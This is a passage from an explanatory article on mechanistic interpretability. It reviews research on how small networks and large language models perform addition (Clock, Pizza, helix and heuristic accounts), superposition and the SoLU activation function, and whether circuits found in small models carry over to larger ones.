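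Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the normal attention a network could use. As attention increased, networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Some networks may have used both. More worryingly, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles at all, and with two to four layers the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. The cut-off for counting as a circle was strict, but other networks had clearly arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those methods for later work. The algorithm that made the task famous is therefore not typical of even slightly deeper networks trained on it.

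McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these differences are shallower than they look. They compare the networks' computation to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how a number can be identified from several remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In their account, neurons with the same frequency narrow the answer down to a set of candidates, and combining a handful of frequencies leaves only one. The networks do this approximately, because their frequencies need not divide the modulus. McCracken and colleagues report the pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain MLPs, with one to four layers.

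On this view, the networks share an algorithm if it is described abstractly enough. An abstract description is more likely to hold in another model, but it predicts less. For example, the shared template doesn't by itself imply that 10 + 3 should be harder for a network than 7 + 6.

### How language models add

Large language models learn ordinary rather than modular addition from text, but the last digit of a sum still wraps round at ten. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the Clock algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using sums of two numbers below 100. All three models represent a number on what they call a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The numbers 36 and 46 therefore share a position on the first three circles but differ on the line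 and the last circle.

To check that GPT-J uses this representation, they ran it on one sum and replaced its vector for the first number with a fitted helix for another number. This raised the logit of the answer to the sum with the new number by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they copied in the new number's whole vector. A general-purpose compression of the same size raised it by 6.1, and a polynomial by only 3.1. The helix fit less well on some other tasks. On multiplication by 1.5, the general-purpose compression did better, so the model's representation of numbers probably has structure that the helix doesn't capture.

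Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the sum through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the two helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the Clock algorithm, although they could not isolate the step in which a model combines two helices into one.

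That missing step matters most for transfer. The Pizza algorithm also produces a circular representation of the sum, so finding one doesn't show how the model computed the sum. Zhong and colleagues' test could help. If the circles for the sum shrink when the two numbers lie nearly opposite each other, the model is using something closer to the Pizza algorithm.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already reached a different conclusion about GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as well as two Llama 3 models. They found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for most of the models' arithmetic, and they could sort 91 per cent of the important neurons into types by what each responds to. On "226 − 68 =", for instance, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes answers in that range more likely. Other neurons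 respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number. The team calls the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", in which many crude rules each add a little to the right answer, and doubts that it amounts to an algorithm.

In a test of the idea, removing one type of neuron at a time reduced accuracy on sums to which the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. Accuracy generally fell less on other sums. The rules are also unreliable. For example, a neuron that usually responds to even numbers may fail to respond to a particular even number. When the model made mistakes, it still had enough relevant rules, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support.

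The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers reads the circle that repeats every 2, and one that responds to a range of results could be reading the line or the circle with the longest period. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that GPT-J's important neurons respond in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so both teams may be describing many of the same neurons. They disagree about whether these neurons together carry out one calculation. Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the last digit and the rough size of 36 + 59 through separate pathways, which would fit either view.

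GPT-J gets about a fifth of these sums wrong, so it can't be running any algorithm exactly. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be one method among several, and that a model that reads numbers digit by digit, as Gemma 2 does, must need something more. The circular representation of numbers has clearly carried over from the small networks, with cycles that suit decimal notation, but it is still an open question whether the algorithm has too.

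### Superposition and an activation function that hid it

The toy models of superposition stored more features than they had dimensions by using overlapping directions when features were rare. Most of what a language model needs to recognise is also rare, so language models should represent more features than they have neurons, and a model that could not do so should predict text less well.

An experiment from a few months earlier supports this, although its aim was to make neurons readable. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, trained language models with a new activation function in their MLP layers, called SoLU:

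SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax gives each neuron a share of a fixed total, with most of it going to the largest values. A feature that uses a single neuron therefore passes through nearly intact, while one spread across many neurons shrinks. This pushes the model to give each feature its own neuron. The neurons became easier to interpret, but the models performed as if they were 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. This is roughly what we would expect if the models had been relying on superposition.

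Adding another LayerNorm after SoLU eliminated the performance loss. At sizes up to 50 billion parameters, the models then matched ordinary ones of the same size to within about 5 per cent, and their neurons still looked much cleaner. Evaluators who didn't know which model a neuron came from read about 20 passages that strongly activated it and had a minute or two to find a rule covering at least 80 per cent of those activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they succeeded for about 60 per cent of neurons in SoLU models and 35 per cent in ordinary ones.

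The extra LN is also where the trouble lies, because it divides by the spread of the whole vector and so enlarges whatever SoLU has shrunk. In a layer with four neurons, ignoring LN's learned scale and shift:

| Input | After SoLU | After the extra LN |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron: (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) | (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) |
| All four neurons: (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |

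After SoLU, the largest value in the first row is almost nine times the largest in the second. After LN, the two vectors have the same length, so the rest of the model receives both equally strongly. Elhage and colleagues read the neurons' values before LN, where features that use many neurons are almost invisible.

Elhage and colleagues found signs that the model was still using superposition, in small activations that the evaluators never saw. One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". One of the researchers sorted about a thousand passages by whether they fitted that description, and at low levels of activity, unrelated passages were much more common after LN than before it. The sorting was not blinded, so the test was informal. They warned that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they had understood all the features. They later added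 a note that they had become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations, especially once researchers start designing models to do well on that measure.

The alteration was therefore misleading, because it made part of the computation readable and the rest harder to find, and the measure of success covered only the readable part. Drori and Zhang later found that LN had a similar effect in pruned models, where it magnified the few components that remained. The gain from SoLU also shrank as models grew. In the 64-layer model, evaluators could explain 42 per cent of SoLU neurons and 33 per cent of ordinary ones. Elhage and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that neurons in larger models may represent ideas too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes.

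The recovery of performance suggests superposition, but Elhage and colleagues call the evidence circumstantial. They had originally added the LayerNorm because they thought it might make training easier, which could explain some of the improvement. Superposition would also explain why sparse dictionaries find millions of readable features in language models, but Heap and colleagues got similarly readable features from random networks, so this later evidence is harder to interpret than it first appears. The number helix shows that a toy model with one direction per feature is too simple in at least one respect, since a number occupies a line and several circles at once. The idea that language models pack in more features than they have neurons has held up better than any detailed account of how they arrange them.

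### The same circuit at different sizes

These small models differ from large ones in architecture or task as well as size, so comparing models within one family shows the effect of size more clearly. An early study of this kind, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), followed circuits through training and across model sizes. For the IOI task, individual components changed, sometimes late in training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Larger models used more components. The study concluded that circuits from small models can be informative about larger ones.

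Sun and Toneva found that a small Pythia model matched a much larger one on this task, which supports that conclusion, but GPT-2 matched neither. So an algorithm can stay the same across a large change in model size within one family and still differ between families.

Induction heads and circular number representations support the idea that types of component recur more often than complete algorithms, since both recur widely while the steps around them vary or remain unproven. The IOI task complicates this idea, because its algorithm persisted even though the individual components changed. This may be because architecture influences the algorithm more than size does. The choice between Clock and Pizza depended on how freely a network could attend, and GPT-2's second kind of induction head depends on how the model stores positions. If architecture does matter more, a small model from the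 same family is a better guide to a large model's algorithms than one that researchers have simplified by removing MLPs or restricting attention.

Even a small model from the same family can't reveal a mechanism that appears only in larger ones. Yin and Steinhardt found very weak function vector heads in the Pythia model with 70 million parameters, which may be too small to form them. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning grows stronger in larger Qwen3 models. A neuron found in a small model may also split into more specific ones in a larger model. As Elhage and colleagues made their SoLU models larger, a neuron for hexadecimal numbers appeared to split into neurons for individual characters, such as a 3 in a hexadecimal number. A researcher who searched the larger model for the original neuron might find only one of the more specific neurons, or conclude that the original was missing.
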